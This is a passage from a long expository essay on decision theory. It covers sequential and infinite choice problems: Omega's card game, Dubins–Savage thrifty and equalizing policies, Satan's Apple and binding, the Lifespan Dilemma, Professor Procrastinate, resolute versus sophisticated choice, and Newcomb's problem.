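With two cards from the even-odds deck, stopping values of 4 and 16 made the first star worth 8, so a promise of exactly 4 was false, though a promise of at least 4 would have been true.

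The player learns less from a minimum promise than from an exact one. Under exact promises, Omega had to set the two stopping values at 2 and 8, which made the game worth 2. Omega can also keep minimum promises by setting the values at 4 and 16, which makes the game worth 4. The player therefore knows only that the game is worth at least 2, and needs a further assumption to calculate anything more.

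The simplest assumption is that each star actually quadruples the stopping value, making it 4^n after n stars. The chance of drawing n stars in a row is 1 in 2^n, so a plan to stop after n stars is worth 4^n / 2^n = 2^n at the start. Each plan is worth twice as much as the one before, so no finite stopping point is best.

Drawing for ever is worth 0 if the player receives utility only after stopping. In 2009, one participant illustrated this with a player who values only length of life and takes ten seconds to draw a card. If each card carries an even chance of death, a player who never stops lives for 20 seconds on average.

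The minimum promise also fails for this player, because a first star worth 0 is not worth at least 4. The promise holds for anyone who will eventually stop. If the player will stop after N stars, having drawn n of them is worth 4^n × 2^(N−n), which is never less than the 4^n that Omega promised. Promising a minimum therefore removes the conflict between one promise and the next, but an honest Omega still could not make the offer to a player who would accept every card. A one-in-a-million chance of stopping by mistake would make the promises true, but only by making the game's expected utility infinite, because the prizes grow faster than the chance of reaching them shrinks.

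### When drawing for ever is the right policy

The participant who proposed the minimum promise thought that drawing forever could be right, because the prize might be an improvement in something other than the player's own life, which would be spent drawing cards. For example, a player who cares about strangers can keep drawing forever and still benefit them.

Suppose each star heals a group of strangers at once, which adds 3 to the player's utility, and the player's own life is worth 1. A skull kills the player but leaves the strangers healed. On the even-odds deck, a player who declines the first card has a utility of 1. A plan to stop after one star has an expected utility of 2, after two stars 2.5, and after three stars 2.75. A player who never stops draws an average of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 star before the skull, for an expected utility of 3. Plans to stop after more stars get closer to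 3 but never reach it, so drawing forever is the best policy.

This result depends on the benefits arriving while the player is still drawing and on the skull not undoing them. If a skull instead returns the player's utility to the death level whatever has happened before, as in the original arithmetic, drawing for ever is again worth nothing.

The same participant then considered the harder case, in which the player values only their own later actions and cannot draw cards while performing them, and suggested choosing one policy from a finite set. For example, a computer program might make all the player's decisions and have to fit into the memory of the machine that starts the game. There are only finitely many such programs, so one of them is best. The best program draws for as long as possible, then stops and lets the player enjoy the winnings. It resembles a "busy beaver", the program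 of a given size that runs longest before it halts.

A finite set of policies always has a best member, but the player's preferences don't determine which finite set to use. If memory sets the limit, a slightly larger memory would hold a program that stops later and is worth more. The player usually couldn't find the best program anyway, because no general method can identify busy beavers. Something must also make the player stop at the program's stopping point, because taking one more card is still worth twice as much as stopping there.

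Another participant similarly objected that Omega never asks for a strategy for all time, since the player can decide afresh at every round. The reply was that deciding afresh still produces one complete sequence of decisions. If the player can prove that every decision will be "accept", the player is choosing the endless sequence and should evaluate it as a whole. One illustration used strings of digits, where a string of n ones followed by endless twos has value n and every other string has value 0. Adding a one always improves a string of the first kind, but the string of only ones is worthless, so the values of the finite runs do not determine the value of the infinite one.

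### Thrifty and equalizing policies

Mathematicians had already studied this problem in the theory of gambling. In the 1960s Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, whose decision theory separates states from outcomes, worked out when a gambler's policy is optimal, that is, when no available policy has a higher value. *Thrifty and equalizing policies* (2023) gives a short proof of their result.

The attainable value of a position is the lowest number that no policy can exceed from there. Some policy may reach this number, or policies may only get arbitrarily close to it. Attainable value cannot rise on average as the game proceeds, because it already includes the benefit of every good choice the player might make later. It falls on average when the player makes a mistake that no later choice can repair.

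A policy is thrifty if it never makes such a mistake. It is equalizing if the player eventually collects the value the policy has preserved, so that the amount left to collect shrinks to zero on average. By the theorem, a policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing.

The proof compares three numbers. Let V* be the attainable value at the start, and V the value that the policy actually delivers. At each stage of the game, add what the player has collected so far to what they can still attain, and take the average. Let Λ be the number that this average approaches in the long run. Provided rewards are never negative,

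V* ≥ Λ ≥ V.

The gap between V* and Λ is the value that the policy loses through mistakes, and the gap between Λ and V is the value that it preserves but never collects. An optimal policy has V = V*, which requires both gaps to be zero. The proof in *Thrifty and equalizing policies* discounts later rewards, but David Blackwell used the same idea in 1970 for problems where the goal is to maximize total reward, as in the card game. In *A Note on the Characterization of Optimal Return Functions and Optimal Strategies*, Van Dawen (1985) proved a similar result for games with finitely many positions and gamblers who base each choice only on their current position.

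In the game with quadrupled prizes, attainable value is infinite at every point, so it cannot show whether a step loses anything. A game with smaller prizes avoids this. Suppose the odds are even, a skull leaves the player with 0, and a player who stops after n stars receives

2^n × n/(n + 1).

The chance of reaching the nth star is 1 in 2^n, so planning to stop there is worth n/(n + 1) at the start. These values, ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, approach 1 but never reach it, so the attainable value at the start is 1. By the same reasoning, the attainable value after n stars is 2^n.

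| Stars drawn | Payment for stopping now | Attainable value | Loss from stopping now | Value of this plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 460.8 | 512 | 51.2 | 0.9 |

Drawing another card gives the player an even chance of a position with twice the attainable value, so the average stays the same. Stopping always loses value, because the payment is less than the attainable value. The only thrifty policy is therefore to draw for ever.

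But drawing for ever is not equalizing. After n cards, the player is alive with probability 1/2^n and can then attain a value of 2^n, so the average amount still to collect is always 1. The player makes no mistake at any step but collects nothing. The unlimited series of exact promises failed for the same reason, since the total Omega still owed stayed at 2.

A plan to stop after n stars has the opposite defect. The player collects everything that is left, but throws away 2^n/(n + 1) by stopping, an average loss of 1/(n + 1) as measured from the start. No policy is both thrifty and equalizing, so no policy is optimal. A player can get within 1% of the attainable value by planning to stop after 99 stars, but then survives with a probability of about one in 6 × 10^29.

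### Satan's Apple

The theorem explains why a series of faultless steps can end in disaster, but not what a rational player should do about it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) examine this question in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, using a case that involves neither chance nor enormous prizes.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. She wants apple, but she wants to stay in the Garden more. Satan points out that she does better to take the first piece whatever she does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, she gets more apple without penalty, and if she takes infinitely many, she gets more apple and would have been expelled anyway. The same argument applies to every piece, so Eve takes them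 all and is expelled.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the case. The first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, the third an eighth, and each piece gives Eve utility equal to its size. Expulsion lowers her utility by 10. Satan offers the pieces faster and faster, so he has offered them all within two minutes. If Eve takes every piece, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or nearly 1 by taking only the first hundred.

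Eve's utility stays between −10 and 1, so a ceiling on utility doesn't help her. Her choices have the same structure as the last card game. Refusing a piece worth 1/8 permanently lowers the highest utility she can hope for by 1/8, and taking it doesn't, so she avoids a loss at every step only if she takes every piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues treat two versions of the puzzle differently. If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, they think Satan's argument is invalid. It resembles a sound argument about finite choices. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit, and one pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of shoes, socks and shirts. With finitely many outfits, at least one must be best, and any best outfit must include the green trousers, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. This argument relies on there being a best outfit,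 and with infinitely many options there may not be one. Eve should pick some large finite number of pieces, even though a larger number would have been better.

If Eve decides about one piece at a time, what she should do depends on how she expects each choice to affect the later ones. She should refuse the first piece if she thinks that taking it would lead her to take them all and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all. If she can bind herself to a plan, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she cannot bind herself, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece, which leads to her expulsion.

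They make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Advisor 37 wants only what is best for Eve and knows that his decision will not affect anyone else's. So he should advise her to take piece 37, and every other advisor should reason the same way. None of them makes a mistake, but their situation prevents them from coordinating. On this view Eve's reasoning is sound, and her misfortune comes from lacking a useful ability.

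An advisor who follows evidential decision theory could disagree. If he thinks the others are like him, his own refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, which might be reason enough to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this argument because they are causal decision theorists.

They also consider the objection that Eve's choices are irrational as a sequence even if each one is rational. They answer that people only face individual decisions, so a rule about whole sequences would give Eve no reason to refuse any particular piece. A plan she remains free to revise does not help either, because once she has taken a million pieces, the next one is still worth having.

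Binding can save Eve only if it is very reliable. Suppose she commits to refusing every piece but has a one in ten million chance of taking each one by mistake, independently of the others. Over an infinite series she will almost certainly take infinitely many pieces. These occasional mistakes ruin a plan that would otherwise have been safe, whereas in the card game a mistake ends a run of draws that would have gone on forever.

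### Binding and its critics

Meacham thinks this defence excuses too much. He takes it to rest on what he calls the Binding Principle, on which counterintuitive results do not count against a theory of rational choice if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He objects that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision, with additional options. Eve would be fine in that situation, but this does not improve the advice she gets in her actual one. He compares her to a man hiding from a nearly perfect predictor, who would have a better chance if he could toss a coin whose result the predictor could not foresee, but who has no coin.

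Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no other theory could avoid it without the agent binding herself. But he argues that this does not help causal decision theory, because other rules do keep Eve in the Garden. Under one of them, which he calls cohesive decision theory, an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. She uses her initial beliefs and utilities to find the best complete policy, then does what it prescribes for her present situation. The policy can respond to new information, since it specifies what to do in each situation she might face.

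Where no policy is best, Meacham allows any that is good enough. If the policies' values have an upper limit, the agent may choose any policy within 1/10^k of it, for some large k. If they have no limit, she may choose any policy worth at least 10^k. In the game with a limit of 1, setting k to 2 allows a player to stop after 99 or more stars. In the game with quadrupled prizes, setting k to 6 requires a plan for at least 20 stars. In both games the rule excludes drawing for ever, which is worth 0. The rule does not specify k, so the choice is arbitrary, like the size of the computer's memory.

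Cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. Defenders of resolute choice, who hold that an earlier plan can give an agent a reason to carry it out, can say that she must stop if she planned to. In both cases, the dispute with Arntzenius and colleagues is about the moment after the last planned piece, when Eve can see that one more would do no harm if she took no others. They think only the consequences of taking the extra piece matter, while their opponents think the policy she would be following if she took it matters too.

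Meacham has a further argument that does not depend on intuitions about that moment. By the standards of causal decision theory, the best rule for Eve to adopt at the outset is one that makes her take only the first hundred pieces. It seems a weakness in a theory that its followers would prefer, before the game starts, to follow another one. But Meacham's alternative also has drawbacks. For example, an alcoholic might know that she would enjoy an evening at a bar if she did not drink, but expect to drink if she goes. The best policy is to go and stay sober, so under the cohesive rule she should go, even though she does not expect to stay sober.

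Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace these puzzles to what they call discontinuity at infinity. The options improve step by step towards a limit, but the option at the limit is much worse than all of them. They show that an agent with such preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one until it is back where it started, but poorer. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

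Suppose Eve holds every piece and so faces expulsion. She would pay a small fee to exchange them all for the first piece alone. She would then pay a smaller fee to exchange the first piece for the first two, a still smaller fee to exchange those for the first three, and so on. If the fees shrink quickly enough, every exchange is an improvement. After infinitely many exchanges, she has all the pieces again, still faces expulsion, and has paid all the fees. Yet her preferences are not circular, and no obvious failing explains her loss. Bartha, Barker and Hájek conclude that if nobody can solve such cases, money pump arguments are invalid. That would remove one of the main reasons for thinking that a rational agent's preferences must obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

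One solution they examine lets Eve revise her expectations about herself as she deliberates. In their model, she either stops for good after some piece or takes them all. She starts with a probability of taking each piece, given that she has taken all the earlier ones. She raises this probability if taking the piece looks better than refusing it and lowers it if refusing looks better, then repeats the calculation with the new probabilities. If she is certain to stop eventually, every piece looks safe, and the probabilities rise. If she is likely to go on forever, refusing looks better far enough along the series, and the probabilities fall.

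Bartha, Barker and Hájek prove that her deliberation can settle only when each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. Stopping after exactly a hundred pieces is one way it can settle, so Eve could stop there without binding herself. But this gives her no reason to stop. If she expects to refuse piece 101, she is in no danger of expulsion, and the calculation favours taking it. Her probability of taking it stays at 0 only because the rule for revising it multiplies the old value, which is already 0.

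Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, defends causal decision theory without relying on binding. An argument from Eve's loss has to show that her sequence of choices is defective because a better one was available. But every sequence she could follow has a better alternative. If that makes a sequence irrational, they all are, and the argument gives no reason to blame a theory for leading her to a particular one. One might reply that expulsion leaves Eve worse off than she was at the start, while taking a hundred pieces does not. Bales answers that the status quo has no special importance, and that knowingly doing worse than one could have done is no better.

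This reply shows that Eve must fall short, but not that every way of falling short is equally bad. If she stops after a hundred pieces, she is less than 10^−30 below the limit of what she could have had, and if she takes them all, she is 10 below it. Arntzenius and colleagues themselves suggest that where no option is best, we should rank the options instead of asking which is rational. Any such ranking places expulsion low, which counts against a theory that leads Eve to it.

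### Where the card game differs

Eve can refuse one piece of the apple and still decide freely about the next, whereas a player who stops drawing cards ends the game. The player's forecast of their own later choices therefore matters more. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a case closer to the card game, in which a man called Donald is in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day God makes the same offer again, and Donald accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days in Heaven he is owed keeps growing. Arntzenius and colleagues think he makes the straightforward mistake of evaluating each offer without asking which later offers he will accept.

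Applied to the card game with quadrupled prizes, their diagnosis implies that a forecast of the player's later choices turns out false if the player responds correctly to it at every point. Suppose a player has drawn n stars and is certain of accepting every later card. Drawing another card is then worth 0 and stopping is worth 4^n, so the player should stop at once. But a player who reasons this way can expect to do so again after the next star, and would then stop with four times as much. That makes the next card worth 2 × 4^n, so the player should draw after all.

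Bales uses a related case by Martin Peterson, in which a man, Jacob, is offered one bet after another and will lose his stake with probability 1 if he never declines. If Jacob is certain that he will take every later bet, he should decline the present one, according to causal decision theory. If he is not certain, he does not foresee the loss, and a theory is not at fault because someone who follows it may do badly through not knowing the future, even his own. This answers the charge that Jacob knowingly ruins himself by following the theory. But it leaves him without a settled belief about what he will do. That is a problem for Omega's promise in particular, because the value of drawing a star depends on that belief, and a player who knows exactly how they respond to each forecast has no consistent belief to use.

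### Trouble in a finite series

Everything so far has needed an infinite series of choices, but ordinary agents, who make only finitely many, can run into trouble too. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky describes a series of 2.3 billion trades, each of them attractive, that ends in almost certain death.

Ordinary diminishing returns do not stop the trades. Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of their lifespan, so that living ten times as long always adds the same amount. The first trade increases the lifespan from 10^(10^10) to 10^(10^(10^10)) years, which raises the logarithm from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). Reducing the probability by one part in a million is negligible compared with this gain.

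In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky point out that someone who compares only the start and the end of the series may well prefer the start, however long a life the final gamble offers. But a person who prefers each gamble to the one before, and also prefers the first gamble to the last, has circular preferences. Omega's agent in the story exploits this by charging a penny for the first trade, making the rest free, and charging another penny at the end to restore the original 80% chance. The victim is back where they started and two cents poorer. This money pump works because the victim's preferences are circular, and it needs a very long but finite series of trades. Bartha, Barker and Hájek needed infinitely many exchanges to pump an agent whose preferences are not circular.

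An agent who consistently maximises expected utility, with no ceiling on the utility of a longer life, avoids the pump by refusing to pay the second penny. For this agent the series has an optimal policy, which is to accept every trade. The policy is thrifty, because each trade raises the value of the gamble, and equalizing, because the agent receives the resulting gamble after the last trade. An agent who could commit to a policy at the start would choose this one, and Meacham's cohesive rule would select it too. If the policy is flawed, neither the inability to make commitments nor a discontinuity at infinity can explain the flaw.

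Anyone who rejects the final gamble but wants to avoid circular preferences has to refuse some particular trade, yet the trades look so similar that no step seems to be the right place to stop. An agent whose utility has a ceiling will reach such a step, because giving up a millionth of the survival probability is not worthwhile once utility is within about a millionth of the ceiling. Yudkowsky's dealer tests this kind of resistance with a second series. He restores the 80% chance and gives the agent a lifespan written as a tower of ten tens, each the exponent of the one below. He then offers a tower with as many tens as that lifespan has years, in exchange for only one part in ten billion of the survival probability. An agent who refuses turns down a much better trade than those they accepted in the first series.

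Arntzenius and colleagues would not require utility to be bounded, a restriction they regard as a last resort. They imagine Methuselah, who says that however small the chance of extra life, he would give up a sure dollar for it if it offered enough extra years. They consider these preferences coherent.

The card game gives the same result when Omega limits the number of cards. With a hundred cards from the even-odds deck and quadrupled prizes, the best policy is to draw them all. That policy is worth 2^100, and the player has about a one in 10^30 chance of surviving. If Omega promises exact utility levels instead, the game is worth only 2, but drawing every card is still the best policy and the chance of survival is the same. Since rewording the promise doesn't change the best policy, a player who wants to reject drawing every card has to change the utilities or give up maximising their expected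 value.

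## Three ways to count one's own later choices

The value of drawing a star depends on the player's later choices, which can be counted in three ways. Attainable value is calculated by assuming the player will make the best choices available, Meacham's cohesive rule evaluates complete plans, and the diagnosis of Donald's mistake in Purgatory uses the choices he will actually make. Savage's and Jeffrey's theories do not obviously settle which way to use because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they appear to concern a single choice at a single time.

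The predicted value of an event weights the agent's later choices by how likely the agent is to make them. The best-case value assumes that the agent will make whichever later choices turn out best. The planned value assumes that the agent will do what it now plans to do. All three are averages over the same histories and differ only in the probabilities assigned to the agent's own acts.

### Professor Procrastinate

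The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the standard example in 1986, adapting a case that Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) published in 1978. In Chung's retelling (*On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, 2019), an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome, because then nobody reviews the book.

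Let the utility be 10 for accepting and writing, 0 for accepting and not writing, and 5 for declining. In the original story, the professor would certainly fail to write. Suppose instead that he has a 10% chance of writing if he accepts.

The predicted value of accepting is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so he does better by declining. The best-case value is 10, because he is able to write the review, so by that measure he should accept.

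The planned value is also 10 if he now plans to write, but this assumes he will carry out the plan. If making the plan raises his chance of writing to p, accepting is worth 10p, which is more than 5 only if p is above one half. The 10% may already allow for his good intentions. If he sincerely plans to write every review he accepts but finishes one in ten, he has no grounds for expecting 10.

### Actualism and possibilism

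Moral philosophers use the case to ask what the professor ought to do. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if he declined than if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform over his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) stresses that the two sides can agree about what he is able to do and still disagree about which of his abilities matter.

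The main objection to possibilism is that someone who acts on it may bring about the worst outcome. In Goldman's original case, a graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes them, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, somebody else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student gets no job. It is hard to believe the professor ought to agree when she isn't going to write the comments.

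Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, and a conditional one to decline given that she won't write them. They say that a friend who knows her habits should tell her to decline, but that this doesn't show that the advice is true. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right.

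Actualism faces the opposite complaint, that it lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. On this view, the professor's laziness frees her from any duty to help the student. In a more disturbing case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, but actualists have to say that he should kill one person today.

These objections have most force when the question is what someone owes to others. Christopher Woodard describes a case with the same structure in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith would benefit from a trip, but she is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. Woodard thinks she plainly should not buy one. Even if the best-case value describes an obligation, it is a poor forecast. A possibilist and an actualist can agree that the ticket would probably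 go to waste, and that a book review with a 10% chance of appearing is worth 1 in expectation.

Jackson and Pargetter are unusual actualists because they think the professor ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of why he can still do everything he ought, even though he cannot do both. He ought to say no because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that would be false, and he would never have been obliged to say no. His obligations therefore depend on a fact about his later conduct that he can make true or false.

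Goldman came to think that the relevant question is what an agent can bring about by wanting to now. In one sense the professor can write the review, because he can accept and then sit down and write it. In a narrower sense he can write it only if wanting now to write it would result in his writing it later. On views that use the narrower sense, the planned value counts if the plan would work. Otherwise the professor has to treat his later laziness as a fact that he can't change by what he wants now.

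### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists reached the same question by studying people whose preferences change over time. In 1955, Robert Strotz distinguished between naive people, who expect their later selves to share their present preferences, and sophisticated people, who predict their later behaviour correctly. Peter Hammond wrote about a similar contrast in 1976.

Collins's example in *Sophisticated present bias* is a choice between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks. The agent multiplies the value of money by 0.95 for each week of delay, and by another 0.95 if the money does not arrive immediately. The table shows what happens if the agent can reconsider next week.

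| Payment | Value today | Value next week |
|---|---|---|
| $100 next week | 90.25 | 100 |
| $110 in two weeks | 94.31 | 99.28 |

Today the agent prefers to wait for the $110, but next week the $100 will be immediate and look slightly better. A naive agent plans to wait and then takes the $100, so its planned value of 94.31 is wrong. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and values the opportunity at 90.25.

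Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to do something else. The planned value is also the predicted value, because the agent can rely on itself to follow the plan.

McClennen's main argument against sophisticated choice is that sophisticated agents will pay for help they could do without, according to *The feasibility of resolute choice* (2012), a chapter on the objections to his view. Suppose someone offers to hold the money and pay out $107 in two weeks, with no chance to change the arrangement. A sophisticated agent accepts, because the offer is worth 91.74 to it today and the $100 it would otherwise take is worth only 90.25. It ends up with $107 when it could have had $110 on the same day by waiting. A defender of sophisticated choice will answer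 that the $110 was never really available, since the agent would have taken the $100, which is the same point the actualist makes about the professor.

The objection to resolute choice is that it seems to ask the agent to act against its own preferences only because it once made a plan. Next week, the agent gives up something it values at 100 for something it values at 99.28. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and David Gauthier reply that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves the agent's concerns overall, rather than judge each act by itself. Critics find some consequences of this view hard to accept, such as the conclusion that a person should drink a harmful toxin because they gained by planning to drink it.

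Michael Bratman gives plans a more limited role. He thinks rationality favours keeping to a plan if there is nothing wrong with it, and that an agent should consider how it will see the matter when the plan is complete. Somebody who keeps postponing their retirement savings will later regret it, which is a reason to stick to the plan to save. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the agent needs a plan at all. A person who takes a break from an urgent memo to browse the web can always browse for one more second without harm, and only has to stop in time to finish the memo.

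Much of the disagreement depends on an assumption called separability, which implies that what is rational at a later point does not depend on earlier acts or plans. One can therefore evaluate the rest of a decision problem as if it were new. Sophisticated choice relies on this assumption. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, rejects it in favour of what he calls wise choice. He is mainly concerned with agents who violate the independence axiom and may therefore prefer one plan at the start and another halfway through, even if their tastes never change.

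Hey reports an experiment in which subjects made two decisions about allocating a sum of money, with a random event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or ignored the future. This suggests that a plan is often good evidence of what someone will do, though allocating money in an experiment is very different from deciding whether to risk one's life on another card.

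### Working backwards

Sophisticated agents plan by backward induction. They first work out what they would choose at the last decision, then what they would choose at the one before it, taking the last choice as given, and so on back to the present.

In this example, the player can draw at most three cards from the even-odds deck. Drawing a skull leaves the player with a utility of 0. Stopping after zero, one, two or three stars gives a utility of 1, 4, 6 or 20, respectively. The table starts with the final decision.

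| Stars drawn | Utility from stopping | Value of drawing again |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | ½ × 20 = 10 |
| 1 | 4 | ½ × 10 = 5 |
| 0 | 1 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |

The player draws every card, and the event "the first card is a star" is worth 5. A player who looked only one card ahead would instead stop after one star, because 4 is more than ½ × 6 = 3.

Now suppose the player will lose their nerve after two stars and stop, although going on would be better. Backward induction must start from this fact, so two stars are worth 6 and a second card is worth only 3. A player who foresees this stops after the first star with 4. One who doesn't foresee it takes the second card and then stops, so for that player the first star was worth 3. The best-case value is still 5, as is the value for a resolute player who plans to draw all three cards and does so.

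The three values are equal under fairly ordinary conditions. The player must keep the same preferences and revise their beliefs on the evidence in the usual way. They must maximise expected utility at every decision, know that they will, and plan accordingly. The series of choices must be finite, and nobody may have set the prizes based on a prediction of the player's plan. The best choice at each point is then also part of the best complete policy, so the player plans it, carries it out and can predict that they will. In the three-card game, all three values of the first star are 5.

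Without a last card, backward induction has no starting point, and the values can differ even for a player who never stops earlier than planned. In the unlimited game where stopping after n stars gives 2^n × n/(n + 1), the first star has a best-case value of 2. It has a planned value of ¼ × 6 = 1.5 for a player who plans to stop after the third star, and a predicted value of 0 for a player who will never stop.

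### Later choices as evidence

The condition about prediction matters because an agent's later acts may be evidence about prizes that somebody has already set. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work out how the two main decision theories apply to a series of choices. They assume that the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime. At each step it acts, observes a result e with some utility u(e), and acts again. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is the next action, the value of following a policy is

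V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(after e)],

where the last term is the value of continuing with the policy after observing e.

This formula conditions only on the next action. An evidential decision theorist could instead condition on the whole remaining policy, replacing P(e | h, a) with P(e | h, a, and the agent's later choices under the policy). The agent would then treat its choices next year as evidence about what it will observe today. Everitt and colleagues find these two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory, which agree when only one decision remains.

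Causal decision theory has only one extension. A causal theorist evaluates an act by supposing that something sets the act from outside, which cuts the connection between the act and any hidden facts that would normally have led to it. Setting one act therefore provides no evidence about those facts, and neither does setting the later acts as well. Everitt and colleagues prove that the two versions of the formula give the same probabilities.

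They illustrate the difference with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player may look into the closed box before choosing. The predictor is wrong one time in a hundred, and the box is equally likely to be full or empty before we take the player's choices into account. The table gives the dollar values of four policies.

| Policy | Evidential, next action only | Evidential, whole policy | Causal |
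|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take only the closed box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both boxes | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take only the closed box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both boxes | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The first row shows the disagreement most clearly. Looking alone is not evidence about the prediction, so an agent who conditions only on looking expects to find the million half the time. An agent who conditions on the whole policy also considers that it will leave the open box alone whatever it sees. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so the chance of finding the million is 99%.

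But the agent would not keep to that policy, which has a planned value of 990,000. Once it has seen the million, taking only the closed box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,001,000. If it sees that the box is empty, taking both is also better by $1,000. The agent will therefore take both boxes after looking. When it conditions on the whole policy, looking and then taking both is worth 11,000.

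Everitt and colleagues exclude such plans by requiring each choice in a policy to be the best one when the agent makes it. Under this requirement, both evidential agents choose not to look and take only the closed box. The causal agent is indifferent to looking because it will take both boxes either way.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a case in which the two evidential agents act differently. Half of all agents have a parasite that lowers their utility by 10 and makes them more likely to pet kittens. Seeing a doctor cures it but lowers utility by 4. An agent who conditions only on skipping the doctor values skipping at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. An agent who also treats its policy of not petting a kitten as evidence of health values skipping at about −3.5, so it skips the doctor.

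This second result depends on a meaningless choice in the calculation. An agent who meets no kitten still chooses between two actions, each with probability one half. Conditioning on that choice halves the weight of the histories without a kitten, in all of which the agent is ill. If we remove the choice, −3.5 becomes −5.1, and this agent sees the doctor too.

### The forecast behind Omega's promise

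Whether Omega's promise is true depends on the choices the player will actually make. In the three-card game, suppose Omega has fixed the prizes and announces that the first star is worth 5. This is true if the player will draw all three cards, but false if the player foresees a loss of nerve and stops with 4, or doesn't foresee it and gets 3. A promise of at least 5 would also be false in both of those cases. The best-case value is only an upper limit on what Omega can truthfully promise with those prizes.

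Omega may use the player's plan as evidence, and a resolute player's plan may be all the evidence it needs. But if the player will abandon the plan, Omega has to use the choices the player will make instead. It must therefore use the predicted value, based on its own correct forecast instead of the player's guess.

Omega's forecast for Professor Procrastinate may differ from 10%. If the 10% measures a real chance, such as the chance that a free week turns up, accepting is worth 1 by Omega's forecast too. But if it only reflects how little the professor knows about himself, Omega may know that he will not write, and accepting is then worth 0.

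Omega could still promise him that accepting is worth exactly 6 by adding a gift worth 6 to the history in which he accepts and doesn't write. It would then have to predict what he does once he knows about the gift. If the news cheered him up enough that he wrote the review, accepting would be worth 10 and the promise would be false.

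## Payoffs that depend on a prediction of the choice

Basing a prize on a prediction of the agent's later choice causes less trouble when the prize is money. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. It is the best-known case in which causal and evidential decision theorists choose differently.

### Newcomb's problem

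The player may take only the closed box or may also take the open box, which holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The player knows these rules but not the prediction, and has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
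|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, and the player's utility is proportional to money. An evidential decision theorist weights each payment by its probability given the act. Taking only the closed box is then worth

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000,

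and taking both boxes is worth

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right with probability R, taking one box has an expected payoff of 1,000,000R and taking both has an expected payoff of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), so an evidential decision theorist takes one box whenever R is above 50.05%.

A causal decision theorist weights the payments by the probability p that the closed box is full, which the player can no longer affect. Taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p. The payoff table gives the same result without probabilities, because in each column the payment for taking both boxes is $1,000 more than the payment for taking one.

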